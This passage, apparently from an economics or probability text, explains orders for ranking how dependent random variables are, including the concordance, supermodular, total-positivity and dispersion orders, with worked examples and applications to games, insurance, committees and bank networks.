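A theorist can rank the shared-signal example at k = 0.4 against the same example at k = 0.1 by checking that the marginals agree and then comparing the joint distribution functions. Let F(s, t) be the probability that X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t, and let G(s, t) be the probability that Y₁ ≤ s and Y₂ ≤ t. The pair Y ranks above the pair X in the concordance order if the marginals are the same and G(s, t) ≥ F(s, t) at every point. Where s or t is the highest possible value, F and G equal the same marginal, so a table with p rows and q columns needs only (p − 1)(q − 1) comparisons, which is four in the shared-signal example.

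| Probability that | k = 0.1 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ ≤ 0 and X₂ ≤ 0 | 4/30 | 6/30 |
| X₁ ≤ 0 and X₂ ≤ 1 | 7/30 | 8/30 |
| X₁ ≤ 1 and X₂ ≤ 0 | 7/30 | 8/30 |
| X₁ ≤ 1 and X₂ ≤ 1 | 14/30 | 16/30 |

The pair at k = 0.4 ranks higher, and in general a pair with a larger k ranks above one with a smaller k. If a and b are the marginal probabilities of X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t, then F(s, t) = k·min(a, b) + (1 − k)·ab. Since min(a, b) is never below ab, F(s, t) never falls as k increases, whatever the values of s and t.

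### Four equivalent statements

For two pairs with the same marginals and finitely many values, the following statements are equivalent:

- G(s, t) ≥ F(s, t) for all s and t.
- P(Y₁ ≥ s, Y₂ ≥ t) ≥ P(X₁ ≥ s, X₂ ≥ t) for all s and t.
- E[w(Y₁, Y₂)] ≥ E[w(X₁, X₂)] for every supermodular function w.
- A sequence of elementary transformations turns the distribution of X into that of Y.

Levy and Paroush proved in 1974 that a larger distribution function is equivalent to larger expectations of supermodular functions, assuming that the variables have densities and the functions have a cross-derivative. Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, removed both assumptions and brought in the elementary transformations, which they call correlation-increasing. Tchen (1980), in *Inequalities for Distributions with Given Marginals*, proved the same equivalence in statistics.

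An elementary transformation takes two values s < s′ of one variable and t < t′ of the other. It adds a probability ε to the cells (s, t) and (s′, t′) and subtracts ε from (s, t′) and (s′, t). Every row and column keeps its total, and the mean of w changes by

ε·[w(s, t) + w(s′, t′) − w(s, t′) − w(s′, t)],

which is nonnegative when w is supermodular. Elementary transformations therefore raise every supermodular expectation. Larger supermodular expectations imply a larger distribution function, because the indicator of the event that X₁ ≤ s and X₂ ≤ t is supermodular. The upper tails add nothing new, since

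P(X₁ > s, X₂ > t) = 1 − P(X₁ ≤ s) − P(X₂ ≤ t) + F(s, t),

and the marginal terms are common to both pairs.

It remains to get from a larger distribution function back to elementary transformations. Let the values be 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let D(s, t) = G(s, t) − F(s, t). Consider a transformation of size α on four neighbouring cells whose lowest corner is (s, t). It raises the distribution function by α at (s, t) and leaves it unchanged everywhere else, because any other point has below it either none of the four cells, or one that gains and one that loses, or all four. Applying a transformation of size D(s, t) at every corner therefore turns F into G. The sizes are nonnegative exactly when G ≥ F, and no other set of sizes would work. Adding up their effects gives

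E[w(Y₁, Y₂)] − E[w(X₁, X₂)] = Σₛ Σₜ D(s, t)·[w(s+1, t+1) + w(s, t) − w(s+1, t) − w(s, t+1)].

Levy and Paroush obtained the continuous version by integrating by parts, with the cross-derivative of w in place of the bracket.

Moving from one distribution to another by transformations on neighbouring cells can require negative probabilities along the way, which transformations on any rectangle avoid. Suppose X puts probability 1/2 on each of (0,2) and (2,0), and Y puts 1/2 on each of (0,0) and (2,2). The sum above uses four neighbouring transformations of size 1/2, but whichever comes first would push a cell below zero, since each takes probability from a cell that has none. A single transformation on the four corners of the table turns X into Y directly. Epstein and Tanny allow transformations on any rectangle and prove, by induction on the rows, that every intermediate table can be a probability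 distribution. Meyer and Strulovici (2015), in *Beyond Correlation*, use only neighbouring cells and require only that the transformations sum to the difference between the two distributions. This leaves four transformations on a three-by-three table instead of nine, and none of the four is a combination of the others.

### One transformation worked through

The table below, in thirtieths, starts from the shared-signal example at k = 0.1 and applies one transformation of size 2/30 to the cells where both variables are 0 or 1.

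| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 4 → 6 | 3 → 1 | 3 |
| X₁ = 1 | 3 → 1 | 4 → 6 | 3 |
| X₁ = 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row and column still sums to 10. The probability that both variables are 0 rises from 4/30 to 6/30, and the other three entries of the distribution function stay at 7/30, 7/30 and 14/30. Three more transformations complete the move to k = 0.4. The one with lowest corner (1,1) has size 2/30, and those with lowest corners (0,1) and (1,0) have size 1/30 each. These sizes are the differences between the columns of the earlier table.

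With larger rectangles, three transformations of size 1/30 are enough, one for each pair of values (0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 0 and 2). In general, moving from k to a higher k′ takes the same three transformations, each of size (k′ − k)/9.

Transformations also show why merging categories can't reverse the ranking. If a survey records 1 and 2 as a single value, any neighbouring transformation that moves probability between them has no effect on the merged table. Of the four transformations above, only the one with lowest corner (0,0) still changes the merged table.

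### What the order predicts, and what it leaves unranked

The function φ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) is supermodular when φ is convex and a₁ and a₂ are positive. A weighted sum of two variables therefore becomes riskier as their joint distribution moves up the order, and a risk-averse investor who holds two assets prefers the pair whose returns are less dependent. Epstein and Tanny show that the conclusion reverses if one weight is negative, as when an investor sells one asset short to hedge the other.

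Covariance also rises, and so do the rank-based measures of dependence Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. For w = x₁x₂, the bracket in the formula above equals 1, so the gain in covariance is the sum of all the D(s, t). When k rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain is 6/30, or 0.2. If two ranked distributions have the same covariance, every D(s, t) must be zero and the distributions are identical. But a higher covariance does not imply a higher rank. According to Epstein and Tanny, covariance determines which distribution gives the higher expected value only for functions of the form a(x₁) + b(x₂) + αx₁x₂.

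Even a very large gap in correlation may leave two pairs unranked. Meyer and Strulovici (2015), in *Dependence Orderings for Multivariate Distributions*, give an example in which each signal is a common shock plus an independent error. Suppose the common shock takes the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and each error takes −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. If the common shock and the errors swap distributions, each signal keeps the same marginal distribution, but the correlation between signals falls from 0.89 to 0.11. The probability that both signals reach their maximum of 3 nevertheless rises from 1/256 to 2/256, while the probability that both are at least 2 falls from 49/256 to 14/256. A game in which payoffs depend on both players receiving the highest signal could therefore respond to the change differently from one in which signals of at least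 2 are enough.

### An order based on conditional distributions

The concordance order constrains the joint distribution but not each type's beliefs separately. Let a player's type be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let the other player's signal be 1 with probability 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and 3/4 for these types, and 0 otherwise. This pair ranks above the independent pair with the same marginals, because two elementary transformations, one between types 0 and 1 and one between types 2 and 3, turn the independent pair into this one. But a player of type 2 thinks a signal of 1 is less likely than a player of type 1 does.

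Yanagimoto and Okamoto (1969), in *Partial Orderings of Permutations and Monotonicity of a Rank Correlation Statistic*, introduced an order that rules this out. Avérous, Genest and Kochar (2004), in *On the dependence structure of order statistics*, give a version for conditional distributions that are continuous and strictly increasing. For two types x < x′, at the same quantiles of X₁ in both pairs, and a fraction u, let v be the value of X₂ in each pair that has probability u below it given type x. The order compares the probability that X₂ lies below v given type x′. This probability is u under independence, and it is smaller the more a higher type shifts beliefs upwards. One pair ranks above another if its probability is never larger, for any x < x′ and any u.

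Yanagimoto and Okamoto's own version compares F(y|x) and G(y|x), the two conditional distribution functions of the second variable given type x. For all x < x′ and all y and y′, it requires that

if F(y|x) ≥ G(y′|x), then F(y|x′) ≥ G(y′|x′).

With y = y′, this is a single-crossing condition on beliefs. For each threshold y, moving to the higher distribution makes types below some cutoff think it more likely that the other's signal is at most y, and types above the cutoff think it less likely. This implies the concordance order. The difference between the joint distribution functions at (x, y) is the sum of G(y|·) − F(y|·) over the types up to x, weighted by their probabilities. As x increases, this sum first rises, changes direction at most once, and ends at zero because the marginals agree, so it is never negative.

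The definition assumes continuous variables, but the displayed inequality also makes sense for tables, and the shared-signal example satisfies it for any k < k′. The table gives the beliefs at k = 0.1 and k = 0.4.

| Player's own type | Other's signal is at least 1 | Other's signal is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.6 |

Each column switches once from falling to rising, but the columns switch at different types. A player of type 1 becomes more confident that the other's signal is at least 1 and less confident that it is 2. So which types of the other player act determines whether greater dependence encourages this player to act.

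Fang and Joe (1992), in *Further Developments on Some Dependence Orderings for Continuous Bivariate Distributions*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture and often easier to check. The condition is that one can produce the higher pair from the lower one by keeping X₁ and replacing X₂ with a function of X₁ and X₂ that is nondecreasing in both. For example, adding a positive multiple of X₁ to X₂ raises X₂ by more when X₁ is higher, and a rescaling then restores the marginal. Fang and Joe use the condition to show that several common parametric families, including the Clayton, Frank and Gumbel families, move up in this order as their parameter increases.

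The stronger order is worth assuming when an argument works type by type. It also implies that, in a random sample, any rank statistic that never falls as the two rankings come into closer agreement, such as the sample versions of Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, is stochastically larger (in the first-order sense) under the higher distribution. For the weaker concordance order, Yanagimoto and Okamoto prove this only for Blomqvist's statistic, which counts how often both variables fall on the same side of their medians. But the stronger order is not symmetric, because it conditions on one of the variables. When both players' beliefs matter, a theorist may have to check it in both directions.

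### The total-positivity order

Kimeldorf and Sampson introduced an order in 1987 that applies the affiliation inequality to comparisons between distributions. Take two intervals I < I′ of values of X₁, meaning that everything in I lies below everything in I′, and two intervals J < J′ of values of X₂. The odds ratio of the four blocks is

P(I, J)·P(I′, J′) / [P(I, J′)·P(I′, J)].

The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of the other player's signal being in J′ rather than J change when a player's own signal moves from I to I′. As Kimeldorf and Sampson (1989) restate the order in *A Framework for Positive Dependence*, one distribution ranks above another with the same marginals if its odds ratio is at least as large for every choice of intervals. Multiplying out the denominators extends the comparison to blocks with probability zero.

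This order also implies the concordance order. Cutting the two scales at s and t gives a two-by-two table with fixed marginals, so the probability of the low-low cell, F(s, t), determines the other three. The odds ratio increases with F(s, t), so a larger odds ratio means a larger F(s, t).

Unlike the concordance order, the total-positivity order is preserved when players learn that each signal lies in some interval. This information multiplies the probabilities of all the blocks inside those intervals by the same factor, which cancels from the odds ratio. To see how the concordance order can fail, suppose the players in the shared-signal example learn that X₁ is 0 or 1 and X₂ is 1 or 2. The odds ratio of the four remaining cells is (3·3)/(3·4) = 0.75 at k = 0.1 and (2·2)/(2·6) ≈ 0.33 at k = 0.4. Given this information, the signals are negatively dependent, and more strongly so at the higher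 k.

A theorist studying a game in which information arrives in stages might want this protection, but few models provide it. *The TP2 ordering of Kimeldorf and Sampson has the normal-agreeing property* (Genest and Verret, 2002) examines the common Archimedean copulas, which are families of joint distributions with uniform marginals, built from a function of one variable. None of these families satisfies the order's condition, except possibly Ali-Mikhail-Haq and Gumbel-Barnett. The Clayton, Frank and Gumbel families are all Archimedean, so the order of Yanagimoto and Okamoto is usable in cases where the TP2 order is not. Meyer and Strulovici cite Genest and Verret's result when they dismiss rankings based on affiliation as too demanding.

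### Comparing a distribution with independence

Comparison with the independent counterpart, which the opening section used for weak association, turns each of the three orders into a property.

| Order | Property of a pair that ranks above its independent counterpart |
|---|---|
| Concordance | Positive quadrant dependence |
| Yanagimoto and Okamoto | X₂ is stochastically increasing in X₁ |
| Total positivity | Affiliation |

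The last row holds because every odds ratio equals 1 under independence, so ranking above independence means that every odds ratio is at least 1. Kimeldorf and Sampson list nine requirements for an order of positive dependence, among them that it imply the concordance order, treat the two variables alike and place perfect positive dependence at the top. They prove that if an order meets all nine, the property of ranking above independence meets a matching list of seven. Yanagimoto and Okamoto's order does not treat the variables alike, so the theorem does not cover it, but Yanagimoto and Okamoto prove the result in the table directly.

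Association is harder to characterize by an order. The natural candidate, which compares the covariances of all nondecreasing functions of the whole vector, fails for the reason given in the opening section. Kimeldorf and Sampson also consider an order due to Schriever, in which every pair that ranks above independence is associated, but some associated pairs do not rank above independence. Kimeldorf and Sampson left open whether any order meeting their requirements ranks exactly the associated pairs above independence.

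Each order that meets the requirements also preserves its own dependence property. A distribution that ranks above a positively quadrant dependent one in the concordance order is also positively quadrant dependent, and the total-positivity order preserves affiliation in the same way. The concordance order does not preserve affiliation, so a distribution that ranks higher in it is not necessarily closer to being affiliated. The distribution in the shared-signal example is affiliated at k = 0 and k = 1 but not in between. The table gives the odds ratios of two blocks of neighbouring cells and the amount by which the second block violates the affiliation inequality, f(0,2)·f(1,1) − f(0,1)·f(1,2).

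| k | Odds ratio, X₁ and X₂ in {0,1} | Odds ratio, X₁ in {0,1} and X₂ in {1,2} | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 784 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

Affiliation requires both odds ratios to be at least 1. As k rises, the first increases, while the second, which equals (1 − k)/(1 + 2k), falls towards zero. The total-positivity order therefore ranks no two values of k below 1, although it places k = 1, where the signals are identical, above all the others. Even though dependence rises with k throughout, the second odds ratio moves further from the affiliation requirement all the way up to k = 1. The shortfall, which equals k(1 − k)/27, instead grows from zero at k = 0 to its maximum at k = 1/2, then returns to zero at k = 1.

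A theorist who proves a result for affiliated signals cannot use the concordance order alone to extend it to more dependent signals. The extension requires either the total-positivity order or a proof that uses only quadrant dependence.

### Normal pairs

For normal pairs with given means and variances, all these orders agree with the correlation coefficient ρ. In the concordance order, the derivative of the joint distribution function with respect to ρ is the joint density, which is positive. For Yanagimoto and Okamoto's order, let both variables have variance 1. Then X₂ given X₁ = x is normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ², and the probability that the order compares is

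Φ(z − ρ(x′ − x)/√(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ(z) = u. It falls as ρ rises. A player whose signal is one standard deviation higher than another's gives probability 0.28 to values below the other's median forecast at ρ = 0.5, but only 0.09 at ρ = 0.8.

The total-positivity order compares odds ratios. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the odds ratio of the densities at the points x < x′ and y < y′ is exp(ρ(x′ − x)(y′ − y)/(1 − ρ²)), which rises with ρ. Genest and Verret prove that the ranking also holds for intervals of any width, as the order requires. We therefore cannot use a model with two normal signals to tell which of the three orders a prediction depends on.

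## Ranking distributions of three or more variables

With two variables and fixed marginals, the variables are more often jointly high exactly when they are more often jointly low, and either change raises the mean of every supermodular function. Neither link survives a third variable. Call a variable low if it is at or below its threshold and high otherwise. For three variables,

P(all high) = 1 − Σ P(i low) + Σ P(i and j low) − P(all low),

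where the sums run over the variables and over the pairs. The marginals fix the first sum but not the second, and the last term has a minus sign. So if the joint distribution of each pair stays the same, making all three variables more often low together makes them less often high together.

Positive and negative dependence are also no longer symmetric when there are three or more variables. With two variables, reversing the scale of one turns positive dependence into negative dependence. No such reversal exists for three, and three coin tosses can't all have different outcomes. Meyer and Strulovici point out that perfect negative dependence has no obvious definition even for three variables with identical uniform marginals.

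### An example with three binary signals

The distributions F and G below each describe three signals that are 0 or 1.

| Outcome | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Each outcome with exactly one 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Each outcome with exactly two 1s | 1/6 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both distributions. Any two signals are both 1 with probability 1/3 under F and 1/4 under G, so each pair ranks higher under F in the concordance order. Under G, any two signals are independent, but together they determine the third because the number of 1s is always odd. But all three signals are 1 with probability 1/6 under F and 1/4 under G, while all three are 0 with probability 1/3 under F and never under G. The indicators of these two events are both supermodular, but the first has a higher expectation under G and the second under F, so the supermodular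 order does not rank F and G.

This matters when payoffs depend on more than one other player. Suppose that players with signal 1 join a project and players with signal 0 stay out. Under F, a player with signal 1 assigns probability 1/3 each to only the second player joining, only the third joining, and both joining. Under G, the same player assigns probability 1/2 to both joining and 1/2 to neither joining. The expected number of others who join is 4/3 under F and 1 under G, so F gives the stronger incentive to join if each participant adds the same amount to the payoff. If the project needs all three players, G gives the stronger incentive, because both others join with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3.

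Basak and colleagues, who credit the example to Meyer and Strulovici, use it to separate the supermodular order from their own order, concentration along the diagonal. A distribution ranks higher in their order if each player, whatever their own signal, thinks it more likely that another player has the same one. They give the conditional probabilities of a matching signal as 1/3 under F and 1/4 under G, but these are the joint probabilities. The conditional probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2, so F still ranks above G.

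### Five orders

In *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, Meyer and Strulovici compare five orders. For each order, the table lists the quantities that must be at least as large under the more dependent distribution.

| Order | What must be at least as large |
|---|---|
| Greater weak association | The covariance of any two nondecreasing functions of disjoint groups of variables |
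| Supermodular | The mean of every supermodular function |
| Convex-modular | The mean of every convex function of a sum r₁(x₁) + … + rₙ(xₙ), with each rᵢ nondecreasing |
| Dispersion | The mean of every convex function of the number of high variables, for every choice of thresholds |
| Concordance | The probability that all variables are high and the probability that all are low, for every choice of thresholds |

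Greater weak association includes equal marginals in its definition, and each of the other four conditions implies them.

Meyer and Strulovici introduced the convex-modular and dispersion orders. They motivate the convex-modular order with an insurer that pays rᵢ(xᵢ) on a loss xᵢ, after a deductible and up to a cap, and that dislikes risk in its total payment. One distribution of losses ranks above another if, for every such set of payment schedules rᵢ, it makes the total riskier, meaning that mean-preserving spreads turn the total's distribution under the lower-ranked one into its distribution under the higher-ranked one.

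The dispersion order instead starts from the idea that when variables move together, the lowest and highest of them have similar distributions. If two fair coins marked 0 and 1 always agree, their minimum and maximum have the same distribution, but if they always differ, the minimum is always 0 and the maximum always 1. Meyer and Strulovici prove that, at every vector of thresholds, comparing the sorted variables in this way is equivalent to checking whether the number of variables above their thresholds is riskier. For a regulator, this might be the number of solvent banks, with a failure threshold for each bank.

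### How the five orders compare

For two variables, all five are the concordance order under different names. With more variables they separate.

| Number of variables | From strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Three | Greater weak association, supermodular, convex-modular, then dispersion and concordance, which are equivalent |
| Four or more | Greater weak association, supermodular, convex-modular, dispersion, concordance |

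The proof of the top step reuses the replacement argument from the proof that weak association implies positive supermodular dependence. Replacing X₁ with an independent variable lowers the mean of a supermodular function w by a sum of covariances between nondecreasing functions of X₁ and nondecreasing functions of the other variables. If Y displays greater weak association than X, every covariance in the sum is at least as large for Y. The mean after the replacement is also at least as large for Y, by induction, because fixing the first argument of w leaves a supermodular function of one fewer variable.

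The converse fails. Let X consist of three binary variables, exactly one of which equals 1, with each equally likely to be the one. Let Y put probability 17/66 on (0,0,0), 11/66 on each outcome with one 1, 5/66 on each outcome with two 1s, and 1/66 on (1,1,1). Y ranks above X in the supermodular order, but the covariance between the event that the first variable equals 1 and the event that the other two both equal 1 is lower for Y, at 1/66 − 1/3·1/11 = −1/66, than for X, where it is zero.

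The greater weak association order also depends on the starting distribution. Applying the same changes in probability to a distribution that puts 1/2 on (0,0,0) and 1/6 on each outcome with exactly one 1 does produce greater weak association. This happens because a covariance subtracts a product of means, and the mean of a function of two variables can change even when the marginals do not. The other four orders depend only on the difference between the two distributions.

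The supermodular order implies the convex-modular order because a convex function of a sum of nondecreasing terms, one for each variable, is supermodular. Not every supermodular function has this form, even approximately. On three variables with values 0, 1 and 2, let w be the larger of 0 and the sum of the variables minus 3, except that w(0,2,1) = 1. This function is supermodular. Suppose it were φ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃), where φ is convex and each rᵢ is a nondecreasing function of the i-th variable. It equals 1 at both (0,2,1) and (0,2,2). If the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ were larger at (0,2,2), φ would rise from 0 to 1 and then stay flat, which no convex function does. If the sum were the same, r₃(1) would equal r₃(2), so w would be equal at (1,2,1) and (1,2,2), but it is 1 at the first and 2 at the second. Nor is w a sum of other convex-modular functions, since Meyer and Strulovici show that it is an extreme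 supermodular function, meaning that it cannot be split into different supermodular parts.

The convex-modular order implies the dispersion order because the number of high variables is a sum of nondecreasing terms. The converse fails. Let x₁ take the values 0, 1 and 2, and let x₂ and x₃ take the values 0 and 1. Add ε to the probability of each outcome with an even sum and subtract ε from each with an odd sum. The new distribution ranks higher in the dispersion order, but not in the convex-modular order, because the mean of max(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, 0) falls by 3ε − 2ε = ε.

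The last step depends on how many inequalities must hold for one count to be riskier than another. Let c be the number of high variables among n. One distribution of c is riskier than another if it has the same mean and E[max(c − t, 0)] is at least as large for every t = 1, …, n − 1. At t = n − 1, this expectation is the probability that all variables are high. At t = 1, it is E[c] − 1 plus the probability that all are low. With three variables, these are the only values of t, so the dispersion and concordance orders agree. With four variables, there is also an inequality at t = 2, which concordance does not guarantee. The four coins that separated orthant dependence from supermodular dependence earlier fail only this inequality.

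A theorist can check the concordance and dispersion orders point by point. At each vector of thresholds, concordance requires two inequalities, and dispersion requires n − 1 inequalities and one equality. The three stronger orders have no such test.

When the shared-signal example is extended to three variables, one can show directly that a higher k gives greater weak association, and therefore all five rankings. Of any two disjoint groups of the variables, at least one is a single variable, and the mean of a function of that variable does not depend on k. The covariance between nondecreasing functions of the two groups is therefore k times its value at k = 1. That value is nonnegative because, at k = 1, both are nondecreasing functions of one common draw.

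### What binary variables simplify

For three variables that each take the values 0 and 1, the supermodular, convex-modular, dispersion and concordance orders all coincide, and only greater weak association remains stronger. The proof builds the transformations explicitly. Compare two distributions with the same marginals, and let a and d be the rises in the probabilities that all three variables are 1 and that all are 0. Let q₁₂, q₁₃ and q₂₃ be the rises in the probabilities that each pair is jointly 1. The formula at the start of this section gives

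a + d = q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₂₃.

Concordance requires these five numbers to be nonnegative. If they are, and the distributions differ, the difference is the sum of six elementary transformations, two for each pair of variables. One has size q·a/(a + d) and holds the third variable at 1, and the other has size q·d/(a + d) and holds the third variable at 0. Each transformation raises the mean of every supermodular function.

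For the move from G to F, d is 1/3 and each q is 1/12, but a is −1/12. Any elementary transformation that changes the probability of (1,1,1) raises it, so no sequence of these transformations can lower it from 1/4 to 1/6.

Symmetry makes it easier to rank distributions of three or more binary variables. Meyer and Strulovici prove that if both distributions treat the variables interchangeably, the supermodular, convex-modular and dispersion orders all rank one distribution above the other exactly when its number of 1s is riskier. For n variables, checking this takes n − 1 inequalities once the means agree. The three orders also coincide for four binary variables if each outcome is as likely as the one with every 0 and 1 swapped. They then require that the number of 1s be riskier and that each pair of variables agree at least as often. This symmetry arises when a matching process divides a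 good and a bad manager, supervisor, worker and firm into two teams, since the make-up of one team determines the other.

### Elementary transformations with many variables

For any number of variables with finitely many values, the supermodular order still has the description in terms of transformations that it has for two. In *Beyond Correlation*, Meyer and Strulovici prove that a distribution g ranks above f exactly when

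g = f + Σₜ αₜ·t, with every αₜ ≥ 0,

where t runs over the elementary transformations. Each transformation holds all but two variables fixed and shifts probability among four neighbouring cells. As with two variables, the transformations only have to sum to the difference.

If g − f is a nonnegative combination of transformations, then g ranks above f for the same reason as with two variables. For the converse, suppose that g − f is not such a combination. The combinations form a closed convex cone, so a hyperplane separates g − f from it. The hyperplane assigns each cell a weight so that the weighted sum is nonnegative for every transformation and negative for g − f. As a function of the outcome, the weights are supermodular, by Topkis's result that checking two variables at a time is enough. This function has a lower mean under g than under f, so g does not rank above f.

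As with two variables, ranked distributions with the same covariances must be identical. But the theorem does not determine which transformations to use, and their sizes are no longer unique, so a suitable combination has to be found by search. With three binary variables, for example, the cube of outcomes has six faces and therefore six transformations, while distributions with given marginals differ in only four independent ways.

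Meyer and Strulovici turn the search into a linear program. Its variables are the sizes αₜ and, for each cell z, an unexplained remainder β(z), all nonnegative. At each cell, the transformations' net effect in the direction of g − f, plus β(z), must equal |g(z) − f(z)|. The program minimises the sum of the remainders. It always has a solution, since one can set every αₜ to zero and every β(z) to |g(z) − f(z)|. The distribution g ranks above f exactly when the minimum is zero, and the solution then gives the sizes of the transformations that turn f into g.

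Moving from G to F changes probabilities by a total of 5/3 in absolute value. The best combination of transformations shifts 1/9 for each pair of signals with the third signal at 0, which leaves a remainder of 1/3. The program stays manageable for games of moderate size. With three signals per player, it has 27 cells and 36 transformations for three players, and 243 cells and 1,080 transformations for five.

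When comparing many distributions, for example to find the best one, it is better to compute the extreme supermodular functions once than to solve a program for every pair. Nonnegative combinations of these functions generate all the other supermodular functions, and each extreme function gives one inequality that g − f must satisfy. Meyer and Strulovici compute the list with the double description method, which converts the inequalities defining a cone into the rays that generate it. For four binary variables, their list has 42 rows. Five only fix the total probability and the marginals, so 37 inequalities compare dependence.

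The computation grows exponentially in the number of cells, so it is practical only for small problems. Merging neighbouring values shrinks the problem and preserves the order, so if the merged distributions fail the test, the original ones do too. However, the merged distributions may pass even when the originals would fail.

### Common and idiosyncratic shocks

Many models generate dependence by drawing a common shock and then drawing each variable independently from a distribution that depends on the shock. The more the shock matters relative to the independent draws, the more dependent the variables should be. Meyer and Strulovici give conditions under which this holds in the supermodular order, for any number of variables.

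Let the common shock take q equally likely values. Unequal probabilities cause no difficulty if they are rational, since one can list a likelier shock several times. For each variable and threshold, write down the q probabilities that the variable reaches the threshold, one for each shock. Then X ranks above Y if

- under X, a higher shock raises the distribution of every variable by first-order stochastic dominance, and
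- for every variable and threshold, the list for X majorizes the list for Y, meaning that the two have the same sum and that the l largest entries of X's list add up to at least as much as those of Y's, for every l.

Given the shock, the variables are independent, so the mean of a supermodular w depends only on the probabilities of reaching each threshold. Because w is supermodular, raising one variable's probability has a larger effect when another's is higher. The mean of w, averaged over shocks, therefore falls if a high and a low shock move closer together.

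The table shows four models from Meyer and Strulovici. Each has two shocks, and every variable takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Model | P(at least 2): low shock, high shock | P(equal to 3): low shock, high shock |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2 |
| B | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| C | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| D | 1, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |

Model A ranks above the other three. Neither B nor C ranks above the other, because the shock affects only the probability of reaching 2 in B and only the probability of reaching 3 in C. The direction of the shock also matters. Model D's lists are as spread out as A's, but its high shock makes both extremes more likely instead of raising the variable. The probability that one variable equals 3 while another is at least 2 is 1/8 in D and 3/16 in B, so D does not rank above B.

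The theorem covers signals that are each the sum of a common and an individual binomial shock with the same success probability. Moving trials from the individual shock to the common one makes the signals more dependent in the supermodular order, and the result carries over in the limit to Poisson and normal shocks. The result does not extend to arbitrary additive shocks, as the previous section's example of swapping the common shock and the errors showed.

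The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the shared-signal example, the natural common shock is whether the players share a draw and, if so, which one. With a shared draw of 1, a player's signal is at least 1 with probability 1 and equal to 2 with probability 0. With separate draws, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so neither case gives a stochastically higher signal. The first condition therefore fails, even though dependence rises with k.

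### When the marginals change too

A change in the environment often makes players both more optimistic and more alike. If payoffs are nondecreasing and supermodular, the relevant order is the increasing supermodular order, which compares the expected values of all functions with both properties. Meyer and Strulovici show that this comparison can be made in two steps. The first compares each variable's marginal distribution by first-order stochastic dominance. The second adjusts the lower distribution so that its marginals match those of the higher one, then compares the two in the supermodular order.

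The correction changes only the probabilities of outcomes in which at most one variable is above its lowest value. For each variable i and each higher value v, it adds the difference between the two marginal probabilities of v to the probability of the outcome in which i equals v and every other variable is at its lowest. It then adjusts the probability of the all-lowest outcome to keep the total unchanged. Some corrected entries may be negative, but the comparison of means remains valid.

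To see why the second step is necessary, take any supermodular w and subtract a function of each variable separately, so that w becomes zero wherever at most one variable is above its lowest value. The result is still supermodular. It is also nondecreasing, because raising one variable increases it by at least as much as when all the others are at their lowest values, and that increase is now zero. It therefore belongs to the class of functions that defines the increasing supermodular order, and the correction does not affect its mean.

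For three binary variables, a distribution Q ranks above P in the increasing supermodular order if and only if each variable, each pair and all three together are 1 with at least as high a probability under Q as under P, and the probability that all three are 0 falls from P to Q by no more than the sum of the increases in the three marginal probabilities of a 1. If P and Q have the same marginals, this order is equivalent to the supermodular order.

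### Choosing an order

The class of payoff functions that a theorist wants to cover determines the order.

| How the payoff depends on the variables | Order that suffices |
|---|---|
| A sum of terms, each supermodular in two variables | Concordance, pair by pair |
| Something happens only if all variables are high, or only if all are low | Concordance |
| A convex function of how many variables are high | Dispersion |
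| A convex function of a total | Convex-modular |
| Any form of complementarity | Supermodular |

F and G satisfy only the comparison in the first row. Greater weak association does not appear in the table because no class of payoff functions corresponds to it. Its main use is to establish the other four orders.

It is not always obvious whether payoffs are supermodular. Meyer and Strulovici study a committee that interviews candidates one at a time, at a cost to each member, and hires only by unanimous vote. Member i values a candidate at Xᵢ and votes yes if Xᵢ is at least a reservation level zᵢ. The gain from interviewing one more candidate is Xᵢ − zᵢ if everyone votes yes and zero otherwise, which is supermodular in the members' values. In a symmetric committee, a move up the supermodular order therefore raises the common reservation level and lengthens the search. Under majority rule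 the gain is no longer supermodular, because two colleagues who both switch to yes can impose a candidate whom member i dislikes, even when neither could do so alone. Meyer and Strulovici give three-member examples under this rule in which more closely aligned interests shorten the search.

A broader class of payoffs adds inequalities, so fewer pairs of distributions satisfy them all. For four binary variables with fixed marginals, concordance takes 16 inequalities, dispersion 17 and the supermodular order 37. Three are enough if payoffs treat the four variables alike. In a model of six banks, a ranking of two networks holds for one class of cost functions but not for a broader one. In the first network, the banks form two groups of three, and each group pools its projects. In the second, the banks form a circle, and each swaps a third of its assets with each neighbour. For any common failure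 threshold, the number of solvent banks is riskier with the two groups, so any cost that is a convex function of the number of failures is higher on average. But Meyer and Strulovici construct a symmetric supermodular cost function of the banks' actual returns that is higher on average in the circle.

With three players, as with two, a move up the supermodular order need not shift every type's beliefs in the expected direction. Basak and colleagues start from three independent signals, uniform on {1, 2, 3}, and apply the equivalent of six elementary transformations of size α, which gives a distribution that ranks higher in the supermodular order. But the probability that two given players both have signal 2 falls by 2α, so a player with signal 2 thinks each other player is less likely to have the same signal.

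## Establishing that equilibrium strategies are monotone

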